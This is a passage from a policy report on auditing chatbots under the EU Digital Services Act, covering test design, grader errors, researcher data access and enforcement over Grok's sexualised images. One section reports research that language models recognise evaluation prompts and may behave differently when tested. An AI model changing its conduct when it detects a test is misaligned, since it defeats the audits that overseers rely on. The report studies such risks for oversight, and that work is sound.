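Some failures develop only over a long conversation, so auditors also have to track when they happen. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5, using another AI model to play a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudo-scientific ideas. In the ordinary chat window, both versions suggested outside help about equally often. But GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased towards the end, when the user was in more serious trouble. An average over each conversation would have hidden this difference. Many real conversations are far longer than 20 turns.

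Memory adds to the problem, because a chatbot that remembers its users can give two people different answers to the same question. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 US users of ChatGPT and Gemini to enter the same 13 prompts in their own accounts. When asked for company recommendations, the chatbots included Tesla in 93% of answers through a connection without user history, and in 35% of answers in the users' own accounts.

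A chatbot that remembers a user's eating disorder might answer that user's question about dieting differently. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tried to imitate real users by adding old conversations or a short personal profile to the prompt. The profiles produced answers at least as varied as those real users received, so they may be an easy way to include personalisation in a test. These answers may still differ from the ones real users get, so an auditor would have to compare them with answers from real accounts. The audit rules call for auditors to sample from the different groups that personalisation creates.

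### The app and the programming interface

Most researchers test a chatbot through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send prompts directly to the model. This is fast and cheap, but it can bypass the system prompt, filters and other parts of the product people use.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot app. Over nine sets of questions, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. The gap could be much larger on behaviour that matters for an audit, such as whether a chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than in the app. Adding published copies of the companies' system prompts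 to the API requests barely reduced the gap in accuracy.

A chatbot can also behave worse through the API than in the product. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much bad behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as in the chat window, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. An auditor therefore can't correct an API result by adding a safety margin.

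A chatbot's answers on its website can suddenly diverge from those it gives through the API, as Grok's did. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked chatbots to rate a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75 through the API and 72 on the website. In a later round, Grok still gave it 75 through the API but mostly gave it zero on the website, although the model had the same name in both places.

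These results are a strong reason to test the product itself. An API test of the OpenAI model behind My AI would leave out Snap's instructions and safeguards, which may include the part that failed. But testing the product can be too slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that pace, 30,000 single questions would take 25 days, so a version that lasted two weeks would be gone before the test finished. Testing 30,000 conversations of 20 turns would take 500 days. An auditor could go much faster if the company provided a test connection that included every layer of the product, and the auditor could check that connection against a few hundred conversations in the real app.

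### Errors by graders

People can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so auditors would probably use an AI model to grade most of them. When failures are rare, even a good grader raises mostly false alarms. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break the rules and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of its flags are wrong. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contained a failure, the same grader would find at most three failures in 30,000 conversations and raise about 30 false alarms.

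Auditors can fix this by having people read the 33 or so flagged conversations. They can also correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of harmless conversations that the grader wrongly flags, and *r* is the share of real failures that it catches. If the grader flags 0.19% of conversations, with *f* at 0.1% and *r* at 90%, the true failure rate is about 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a similar correction with a confidence interval, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead. All these methods need human-labelled conversations to measure the grader's errors. With *f* at 0.1%, an auditor with only 1,000 harmless examples should expect about one false flag, which is too few to estimate *f* well.

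Missed failures are more dangerous because nobody reads the conversations that the grader has passed. If the grader catches only a fifth of failures, an auditor who finds no flags in 30,000 conversations can rule out failure rates above 1 in 2,000, rather than above 1 in 10,000 as they could if the grader caught every failure.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found that an automated grader did about as badly at checking a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, it caught two of nine recurring problems. It passed every conversation in a batch of 100, in which people found 23 defects. It was worst at catching problems that depend on several messages, such as when a customer fills a basket, mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order.

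The grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but its scoring form had no category for most of them, and the final pass-or-fail check did not use the scores. This is one company's study of one product, so the figures may not apply to others. It still gives auditors a reason to check what a company does with its grader's findings, as well as how accurate the grader is.

Human labels can also be unreliable. The two research assistants who graded each conversation for Kirgis and colleagues agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours. Better training and fewer overlapping categories would probably improve agreement, and the double coding that Sekwenz and colleagues propose would at least show how uncertain the labels are.

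### Models that recognise a test

A language model may answer differently if a prompt looks like a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Each scored above 0.7 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a test result can be biased in either direction if the model detects the test. The model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

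It is less clear how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. For an ordinary chatbot, test recognition is probably a smaller source of error than testing the wrong interface, but an auditor can't assume so.

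The company could also recognise the auditor. Wang, Baumann and colleagues note that platforms may give different accounts different versions of a model without disclosing it. An auditor should therefore open some accounts without telling the company which ones, and compare its test results with real conversations. If test accounts produce one failure in 10,000 conversations and similar real conversations produce one in 1,000, the test is underestimating how often the chatbot fails.

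### Three designs for an audit

An audit could use scripted test accounts, a sample of real conversations, or continuous monitoring that the company runs and the auditor checks.

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | Failures in known situations, unsafe default settings, problems in a version before release | Very rare failures, situations the testers didn't imagine, the effects of months of use |
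| Sample of real conversations | What users received, including in long chats and small languages | Conversations the company didn't keep, and harm that the text doesn't reveal |
| Continuous monitoring | Sudden changes after an update, in any version | Failures that nobody has defined, and errors in the company's own grader |

An auditor can open test accounts posing as, say, a 15-year-old in Poland and a lonely adult in Spain, then follow a prepared script in each conversation. It can repeat the same script after every update, and the test doesn't expose any real user's data. This method suits finding frequent failures, such as those of Grok's image editing, but it is a poor way to find one that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

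Using real conversations makes a test more realistic, but they are very sensitive. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows that a company can use them at scale. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments to forecast how often new models would misbehave. Software first removed account links and identifying details from the conversations, and the paper published only overall rates. An auditor could work under similar limits on the company's premises, reading in full only the conversations that a grader had flagged and a small random sample of the rest.

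The same study left out conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, so its results represent only part of the traffic. An auditor of an image tool could not leave those conversations out. Replaying an old conversation with a new model also becomes less realistic after the first new reply, because the user's next message was a response to the original model's reply.

Continuous monitoring suits a product that changes every two weeks. Pinterest's system publishes daily estimates and alerts an employee when a weekly change exceeds a set limit. Outsiders can also do limited monitoring. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks over time which Wikipedia pages OpenAI's systems flag, and publishes the dates and model names with the results.

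The company would design the measure, so it could choose one that makes its own performance look good. An auditor could test the monitoring by adding 200 known failures to the stream of conversations without telling the staff who run it. If the system caught 180, it would be finding about 90% of failures of that kind. The auditor could then relabel a random sample of conversations the system had not flagged, and check what the company did after each alert.

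Of the three methods, continuous monitoring is the best basis for a yearly audit because it is the only practical way to cover all 26 versions. The auditor would still need its own sample of real conversations to check the company's figures, and test accounts to check new features and how the chatbot treats minors. If a company has no monitoring, the auditor should reach a negative conclusion on that point, even if the chatbot does well on a few hundred test prompts.

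## Access to chatbot data for outside researchers

Academics, campaign groups and journalists can test a chatbot independently and publish their results within days, but they don't have an auditor's access to the company's records and staff. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two ways to request data from a designated service, one for material that anyone can see on the service and one for material that only the company holds.

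### The two routes

Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, such as public posts. A researcher applies directly to the company, which usually provides the data through an API or a searchable library. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and use it to study systemic risks in the EU. The company must provide the data in real time where technically possible.

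Article 40(4) covers data that the company does not make public. Under this route, a Digital Services Coordinator decides who becomes a vetted researcher. If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand for specific data. The European Commission set out the procedure in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, which has applied since late October 2025.

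The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. That was Ireland's regulator for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own coordinator, but it only gives an initial assessment, and the Irish regulator then decides for itself.

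### One request from application to delivery

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe one of the first applications. Their team, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's API did not reliably return, and for internal material such as reported content and the company's guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the online portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026.

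The seven conditions an applicant must meet, summarised in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, cover affiliation to a research organisation, commercial independence, funding, data security, the need for the data, the purpose of the study and free publication of the results. The team failed on five. It could not prove its affiliation because it had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator does not accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for some of this. They had prepared the application like a grant application, and they now advise others to treat it as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officer from the start.

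If the coordinator approves an application, the company has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. Article 40 allows this only if the company does not have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must also propose another way to provide the data. According to the delegated act, commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.

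A company that loses this argument can ask for mediation but must pay for it. The coordinator can decline to take part, and the mediator cannot overrule the coordinator.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer for a good reason |
| The company asks for changes | 15 days |
| The coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| The company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
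| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |
| The company provides the data | By the date in the reasoned request |

If every step took the maximum time, nearly eight months would pass before the delivery date mattered. A chatbot updated every two weeks would have gone through about 16 versions by then. The company can also go to court at any stage of the mediation.

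The national coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Weller said that the coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before they consider approval.

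The access route has delivered nothing in almost 11 months, so it is not yet a check on any chatbot. Some of the delay is understandable, because the data can be extremely sensitive. People who applied in October also had to do so without the Irish regulator's guidance for applicants, which came out in February 2026, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

### What a study of a chatbot would need

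Grok's replies in X threads are public posts, so Article 40(12) applies to them. A researcher who wants data from private chats with Grok, Meta AI or My AI has to request it under Article 40(4). The delegated act gives examples of data that vetted researchers can request. None mentions chatbots, but several fit chatbot data quite well.

| Data | Does Article 40 cover it? | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
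| Public replies | Yes, under 40(12) | They may show or name private people |
| Private conversations | Probably, under 40(4) | They may reveal someone's health, sex life or politics |
| System prompt history | Probably, under 40(4) | Trade secrets, and help for people who want to get around the rules |
| Dates of each version | Yes, under 40(4) | Little, unless the notes describe security measures |
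| Filter logs | Yes, under 40(4) | Help for people who want to evade the filters, and the privacy of blocked requests |
| Internal test results | Yes, under 40(4) | Trade secrets |

Private conversations resemble the "engagement histories" and "interaction data" on the delegated act's list. The applicant must show that the study needs them and that data protection law allows their use. The coordinator can require a secure environment, where researchers analyse the data but cannot take it away. A researcher might ask for 5,000 conversations about self-harm, without names or account details, and publish only the overall results. That seems a fair balance between privacy and safety. But a company cannot provide conversations that a chatbot's private mode deletes at once.

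**System prompts** are harder to place in the delegated act's list, which includes records of changes to "algorithmic or other content moderation systems". An instruction to refuse certain requests works much like a moderation rule, but an instruction to be witty does not. A company could also argue that a prompt is a document and not data. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms tend to narrow the word to predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated figures. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, takes the wider view that Article 40(4) extends to internal documentation. That view fits the delegated act better, because the act's list includes moderation "processes". The trade secret objection is weaker for Grok than for some rivals, because xAI has already published some of its prompts.

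Companies should include version dates with any other data they give researchers. The delegated act requires them to supply the changelogs and other documents that researchers need to understand the data.

Filter logs would show how many requests a chatbot refused or blocked. Outside researchers need that number to calculate a failure rate, and for most chatbots they cannot get it any other way.

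**Internal test results** are on the list as data on "the testing of new features prior to their deployment". This includes the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different users and compares what they do. Any fear the company has that the results will end up in a lawsuit is not one of the two grounds for changing a request.

Researchers also have to describe the data they want without having seen it. Companies must publish catalogues of their data to help, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. The catalogues are supposed to include data on the risks in the company's yearly assessment, so if a company leaves a chatbot out of the assessment, it may be missing from the catalogue too. Researchers can still ask for data that the catalogue doesn't list.

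Both routes apply only to designated services, so the uncertainty about whether ChatGPT's ordinary chats are covered affects researchers too.

### AlgorithmWatch's request on AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit that studies automated systems, applied under Article 40(4) in the week the delegated act took effect. It requested data on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wants to know how many people still visit a website after a search, and how many read the summary and stay on Google. If too few people click through, newspapers and other sources may lose the income that pays for the information in the summaries.

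AlgorithmWatch had also tested AI Overviews itself. In September 2025 it searched Google for information about the German government, and several summaries stated that Olaf Scholz was still Chancellor, months after he had left office. Google had claimed that it did not show AI Overviews for news or politics. In later tests, political searches produced fewer summaries. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google had changed the product because of a complaint that the group and others had sent to the German regulator or for some other reason. Outside researchers can see that a product has changed, but they usually need the company's records to find out when and why.

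The request seems likely to meet most of the legal conditions. Google Search is a designated service, media pluralism is among the fundamental rights in Article 34, and only Google can see what people do after each search. AlgorithmWatch would have to show that it counts as a research organisation, a term that can include nonprofits whose main purpose is research.

Privacy should be manageable, because the group asked how many people click, not who they are. In a separate case under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, Google objects to sharing "people's private search history" with competitors without sufficient anonymisation (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Daily click totals by country would raise that objection far less. Google could also call its click rates commercially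 sensitive, but the delegated act treats this as a reason for safeguards.

The click totals alone would not show whether the summaries reduce clicks, because Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, such as the height of a mountain, where fewer people would have clicked on a link anyway. An A/B test that hid the summaries from a random group of users would avoid this problem. If Google has run one, its results would be more useful than the totals, and vetted researchers may ask for them.

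There is no public report of a decision on AlgorithmWatch's request. The group sent it to the German coordinator, but the Irish coordinator makes the final decision. The ordinary limit of 80 working days ran out around late February 2026, and going by Weller's account in September, the request had not been approved by then.

AlgorithmWatch had made an earlier request on 17 February 2024, the day researchers expected the new access route to open. It asked for data on chatbots ahead of that June's European Parliament elections. The delegated act took another 20 months, by which time the elections were over.

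Google sent the Commission an ad hoc risk assessment of AI Overviews before the EU launch, according to *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* (Ferrari, 2025). The Commission was still reviewing it in August 2025. AlgorithmWatch had not seen the details, which Oliver Marsh, its head of tech research, called "mysterious" in the organization's press release.

### Counting Grok's images

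The best-known measurement of an embedded chatbot came from public posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, studied the images that Grok produced on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from a total of about 4.6 million, and used AI to help label them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results:

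| | Images in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimate for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

CCDH multiplied each share by the total number of images to get the estimates. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts them to 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds.

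The estimate of 3 million has little sampling error, because a random sample of 20,000 is large for something that occurs 65% of the time. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on only 101 images. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and labelling errors could widen that range. For example, the estimate would fall to about 18,700 if 20 of the 101 people were young-looking adults, or rise to about 28,000 if the labelling had missed 20 children. Both estimates also depend on the total of 4.6 million being right.

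The meaning of "sexualised" matters more for the larger figure of 3 million. An image alone doesn't show whether the person in it is real, whether they agreed, or whether the original photograph already showed them in a swimsuit. So the study does not establish that Grok undressed 3 million people without their consent. Vergnolle's statement that Grok made at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images also goes further than the evidence, since 23,000 is the middle of a range and a sexualised image of a child does not meet the legal definition in every country.

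The study also covers only 11 days at the height of the scandal and ended just before X announced its first restriction, so it can't show whether the restrictions worked. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that people without a subscription could still edit images after X claimed to have limited the feature to paying users. The estimate for X excludes images that people made in private chats or in the separate Grok app and never posted.

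CCDH's 65% figure is the share of Grok's images that were sexualised. To calculate a failure rate, meaning the share of improper requests that Grok carried out, CCDH would also have needed the requests that Grok refused, including any that a filter blocked before a reply appeared.

### Other outside measurements

Two other studies of the same episode support the main finding. The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. It used one AI model to detect women and another to classify images as sexual, and people then checked a selection. The newspaper estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's figure is about 273,000 a day, but it also includes men and children.

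*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. In 53% of them, people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok to examine what users had asked for as well as what they received.

In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), Google's Gemini model judged that 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. That is four times the share of sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample. The 2% includes 18-year-olds and images that are not sexualised, so the two figures don't conflict, but comparing them directly could mislead. AI Forensics also found Nazi and Islamic State material, which the other two studies did not set out to count.

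These studies were impressively fast. AI Forensics published its results on 5 January, four days after its collection ended. A researcher who applied for data under Article 40(4) that day could have waited until about the end of April for a first decision. But the method works only because Grok posts its answers publicly. If Snapchat's My AI had the same fault, nobody outside Snap could count the results.

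Without company data, outside researchers can study private chatbots by opening their own accounts and asking questions, as AlgorithmWatch did with Google, or by asking users to donate their conversations. EU data protection law lets people obtain a copy of their own data, including chats the company has kept, and pass it on. The study by Moore and colleagues of 19 people harmed by chatbots used donated conversations. Donations can reveal harm that develops over months, but the volunteers are never a random sample of users.

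### What enforcement has changed for researchers

The Commission has gone much further in enforcing the rules on public data than those on non-public data, under which companies have not yet received any requests.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. Preliminary findings do not oblige a company to change anything, so in the short term they helped researchers mainly by warning the two companies.

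Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, measured how much Instagram's and TikTok's research tools leave out. They ran test accounts on both platforms during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded everything the apps showed them, and then requested the same posts through the research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49.35% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. A chatbot's worst public images would probably disappear in the same way, so a researcher who started late would underestimate the problem. The tools also removed many details about each post, including labels that mark content as AI-generated.

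In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on data access. It found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could have and for how long, and forbidden them to collect posts automatically (scraping). X is challenging the decision in court. Bruns reports that in a tracker where researchers record the results of their own applications, X had rejected about three-quarters and TikTok had approved about three-quarters.

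The decision settled several points for every platform, unless the courts disagree:

- A company may not use high prices to keep researchers away from public data. X had charged $5,000 a month for one level of access.
- Researchers don't need to belong to an institution to use Article 40(12), according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, and may live outside the EU if they study risks within it.
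- A company may not ban scraping by eligible researchers in its terms, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* notes.

The last point matters most for chatbots because a researcher who depends on the company's own tool cannot easily check whether it leaves anything out. It had little immediate effect, though. When Grok's images spread a few weeks later, X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualised images on the platform, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

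Samuel (2026) writes in *X's Data Access Remedies* that X's first proposals to correct the failures were inadequate. The Commission accepted a revised plan on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised free access, faster decisions on applications, and new terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has six months to carry out these promises, so researchers may not see the full benefit until mid-January 2027. The European Board for Digital Services had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the outside audit that will follow, and the Commission added clarifications before accepting it.

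The plan leaves X considerable freedom. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and that removing a ban on scraping does not stop X from blocking scrapers by technical means. They want the auditor to compare the data that X provides with what users actually see. For Grok, the auditor could record 1,000 public replies as they appear on X, then request the same replies through X's research tool a month later.

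## The Grok investigation and other enforcement by the Commission

The Commission can demand internal records that outside researchers rarely see, and only it can punish a very large platform under the DSA for a poor risk assessment. Its main chatbot case concerns the sexualised images that Grok made on X. It opened the case four weeks after those images began to spread widely and, more than ten months later, has not announced any findings.

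### The Commission's powers

Articles 64 to 76 of the DSA set out the Commission's tools, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. It can use them roughly in this order:

1. Request information, either by a simple letter or by a formal decision that obliges the company to answer.
2. Order the company to keep documents that may become evidence.
3. Interview staff, inspect offices, and demand access to algorithms and an explanation of how they work.
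4. Open formal proceedings.
5. Impose interim measures, which are urgent orders to change a service before the investigation ends.
6. Issue preliminary findings, which the company can answer after reading the Commission's file.
7. Accept binding commitments from the company, which settle all or part of the case without a finding of breach.
8. Adopt a non-compliance decision, with or without a fine, and require a plan to fix the breach.

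On 14 March 2024, the European Commission sent questions about generative AI to eight services, including X, Snapchat, Bing and Google Search. According to its list of enforcement steps, the Commission went further with X in January 2025, when it ordered the company to keep documents, demanded information by formal decision and asked for access to its APIs.

Different parts of a case can have different outcomes. In June 2025 the Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress on some issues and issued preliminary findings against it on another on the same day. Meta has also settled part of its case by promising to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If a company ignores a final decision, the Commission can fine it for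 each day of delay. A ban is much harder to obtain. Peers writes that it essentially requires a refusal to remove illegal content and the involvement of a court.

Interim measures would suit a chatbot best because the Commission could order a platform to switch off an image tool within days and settle any dispute over the risk assessment later. To do so, it needs early evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The Commission's list records one announcement that it intended to impose interim measures, in the TikTok Lite case, and no case in which it imposed them.

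When the Commission opens formal proceedings, national regulators lose their power to enforce the DSA against the same suspected breaches, according to IT-Online's copy of the Commission's announcement on Grok. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán is helping with the Grok case but cannot bring its own, so no other DSA regulator can act on the suspected breaches if the Commission is slow.

### Grok's image editing

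On 19 September 2025, the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about Grok's antisemitic posts, which had appeared 73 days earlier. The wave of sexualised images began 101 days after the request.

At the end of December, X introduced a button that let users edit a picture with Grok in one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) links this feature to the estimated 3 million sexualised images that followed over 11 days. People had already been making such images by tagging Grok, but the button made it easier.

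| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | The 11 days covered by the estimate begin |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 9 January | X limits image editing in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
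| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | X announces measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings against X |

On the day the case opened, an official told reporters that X's restrictions had not convinced the Commission, according to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Commission also warned that it might impose interim measures if X did not make "meaningful adjustments". It has not announced any interim measures since.

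### What the Commission must prove

The Grok proceedings concern Articles 34(1), 34(2), 35(1) and 42(2) of the DSA. Opening proceedings does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

A breach of Article 34(1) looks the easiest to prove. The Commission must show that X did not diligently assess the risks from Grok's functions on the platform, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed the chatbot. The Commission would not have to show that any particular image was illegal, or that a proper assessment would have prevented it. Article 34(2) requires X to examine how its algorithms, moderation and other systems affect each risk. If X never assessed Grok, it can hardly have considered, for example, what happens when the chatbot posts an altered picture directly under the original.

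The Commission is also investigating whether X should have done and submitted an ad hoc risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions. It cites Article 42(2), one of the DSA's reporting rules. To prove this charge, it must show that the functions were likely to have a critical impact on X's risks. X could argue that the December button was only a shortcut to something users could already do. That argument has some force, but X would then need to explain why it had not assessed image editing when Grok first offered it. A shortcut can also change a risk considerably by bringing a tool to many more people.

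A breach of Article 35(1) will probably be the hardest to prove, because the Commission must show that X's safeguards were not reasonable, proportionate and effective, and the DSA does not specify how often a chatbot may fail. The number of images helps the Commission's case. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which might help too. X can point out that it introduced restrictions within about two weeks, but the Commission can reply that if X could add them in January, it could probably have added them before the launch.

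X has not published a detailed legal defence. It says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that people who use Grok to make illegal material will face the same consequences as people who upload it. Punishing users is reasonable, but the charge concerns what X did to assess and reduce the risks of its product.

The Commission's list, last updated on 6 November 2026, shows no further step in the Grok case, and Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December. The order to keep documents expires at the end of December unless the Commission extends it.

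### The recommender built on Grok

On 26 January the Commission also extended the investigation of X that it opened in December 2023, which already covered the platform's recommender systems. It will now examine whether X assessed the risks of switching to a recommender based on Grok.

X has less room to dispute that its risk assessment must cover the recommender, because Article 34(2) names recommender systems. It is harder to decide what the assessment should include when related models write replies and rank posts. Suppose Grok and the recommender share a model, and X retrains it to prefer lively answers. Grok might seem only slightly more cheerful, while the recommender starts showing people angrier posts. Testers who only talked to Grok would miss the change in posts, so X would have to compare users' feeds before and after the update.

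### Britain's investigation

Ofcom opened its case two weeks before the Commission but has not reached even a provisional decision. Its powers come from Britain's Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Much like the Commission's case, Ofcom's covers X's assessment of the risks from illegal content and its measures against that content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

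Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok in February 2026. Researchers would use accounts and devices managed by Ofcom and record what they saw. According to the same source, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, a gap in British law that left X as the only target.

In its October update, Ofcom reported that users who had not proved their age could, in some conditions, still see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of its case, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. The update does not include Grok's results in the tests.

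CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, also started its own investigation. Indonesia and Malaysia stopped the harm fastest, by blocking Grok within two weeks. But a block also cuts off people who use a chatbot for harmless purposes, and it does not establish whether the company broke the law. Regulators in London and Brussels have to prove a breach with evidence that will survive an appeal, and they have not finished their investigations.

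### Evidence about the provider's own product

The Commission has completed two cases about risk assessments, both against online marketplaces. On 28 May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping when it should have used specific evidence about Temu. The assessment also did not properly examine how Temu's recommender and influencer promotions could spread illegal products.

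Besides reading Temu's risk assessment, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from Temu and test them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could suffocate a child. The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often shoppers would come across illegal goods.

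Temu disagrees with the decision, according to *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026). Even so, it submitted a plan to correct its assessments, and the Commission accepted the plan on 26 October.

A chatbot provider could make the same mistake by describing the general risks of language models, or by citing the model developer's safety tests. Snap, for example, would need evidence about My AI as Snapchat users receive it, with Snap's instructions and filters. The Commission could check Snap's claims much as it checked Temu's, by hiring testers to open accounts and talk to the chatbot. If Snap rated a risk as low and the testers triggered it in one conversation out of ten, the rating would be hard to defend.

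The Temu case also suggests that the Commission can fine a company for a bad risk assessment alone. The Commission based its decision on the duty to assess risks and did not need a separate finding that Temu's mitigation measures were inadequate. If it takes the same approach to X, it could penalise the missing assessment of Grok even if it could not prove that the chatbot's safeguards broke Article 35.

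On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest of its three DSA fines so far. Its preliminary findings a year earlier had objected that AliExpress underestimated the risk of illegal products and that its moderation had systemic failures. A chatbot provider would make a similar mistake if it lowered its risk score because it had a filter, without measuring how much the filter catches. Before X grades a filter as "managed", it should test the filter with known abusive requests and report how many get through.

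### Outside evidence and known tactics

The Commission's recent cases against Meta and TikTok add to this standard, but they are preliminary. Both companies can still change the Commission's mind or challenge a final decision in court.

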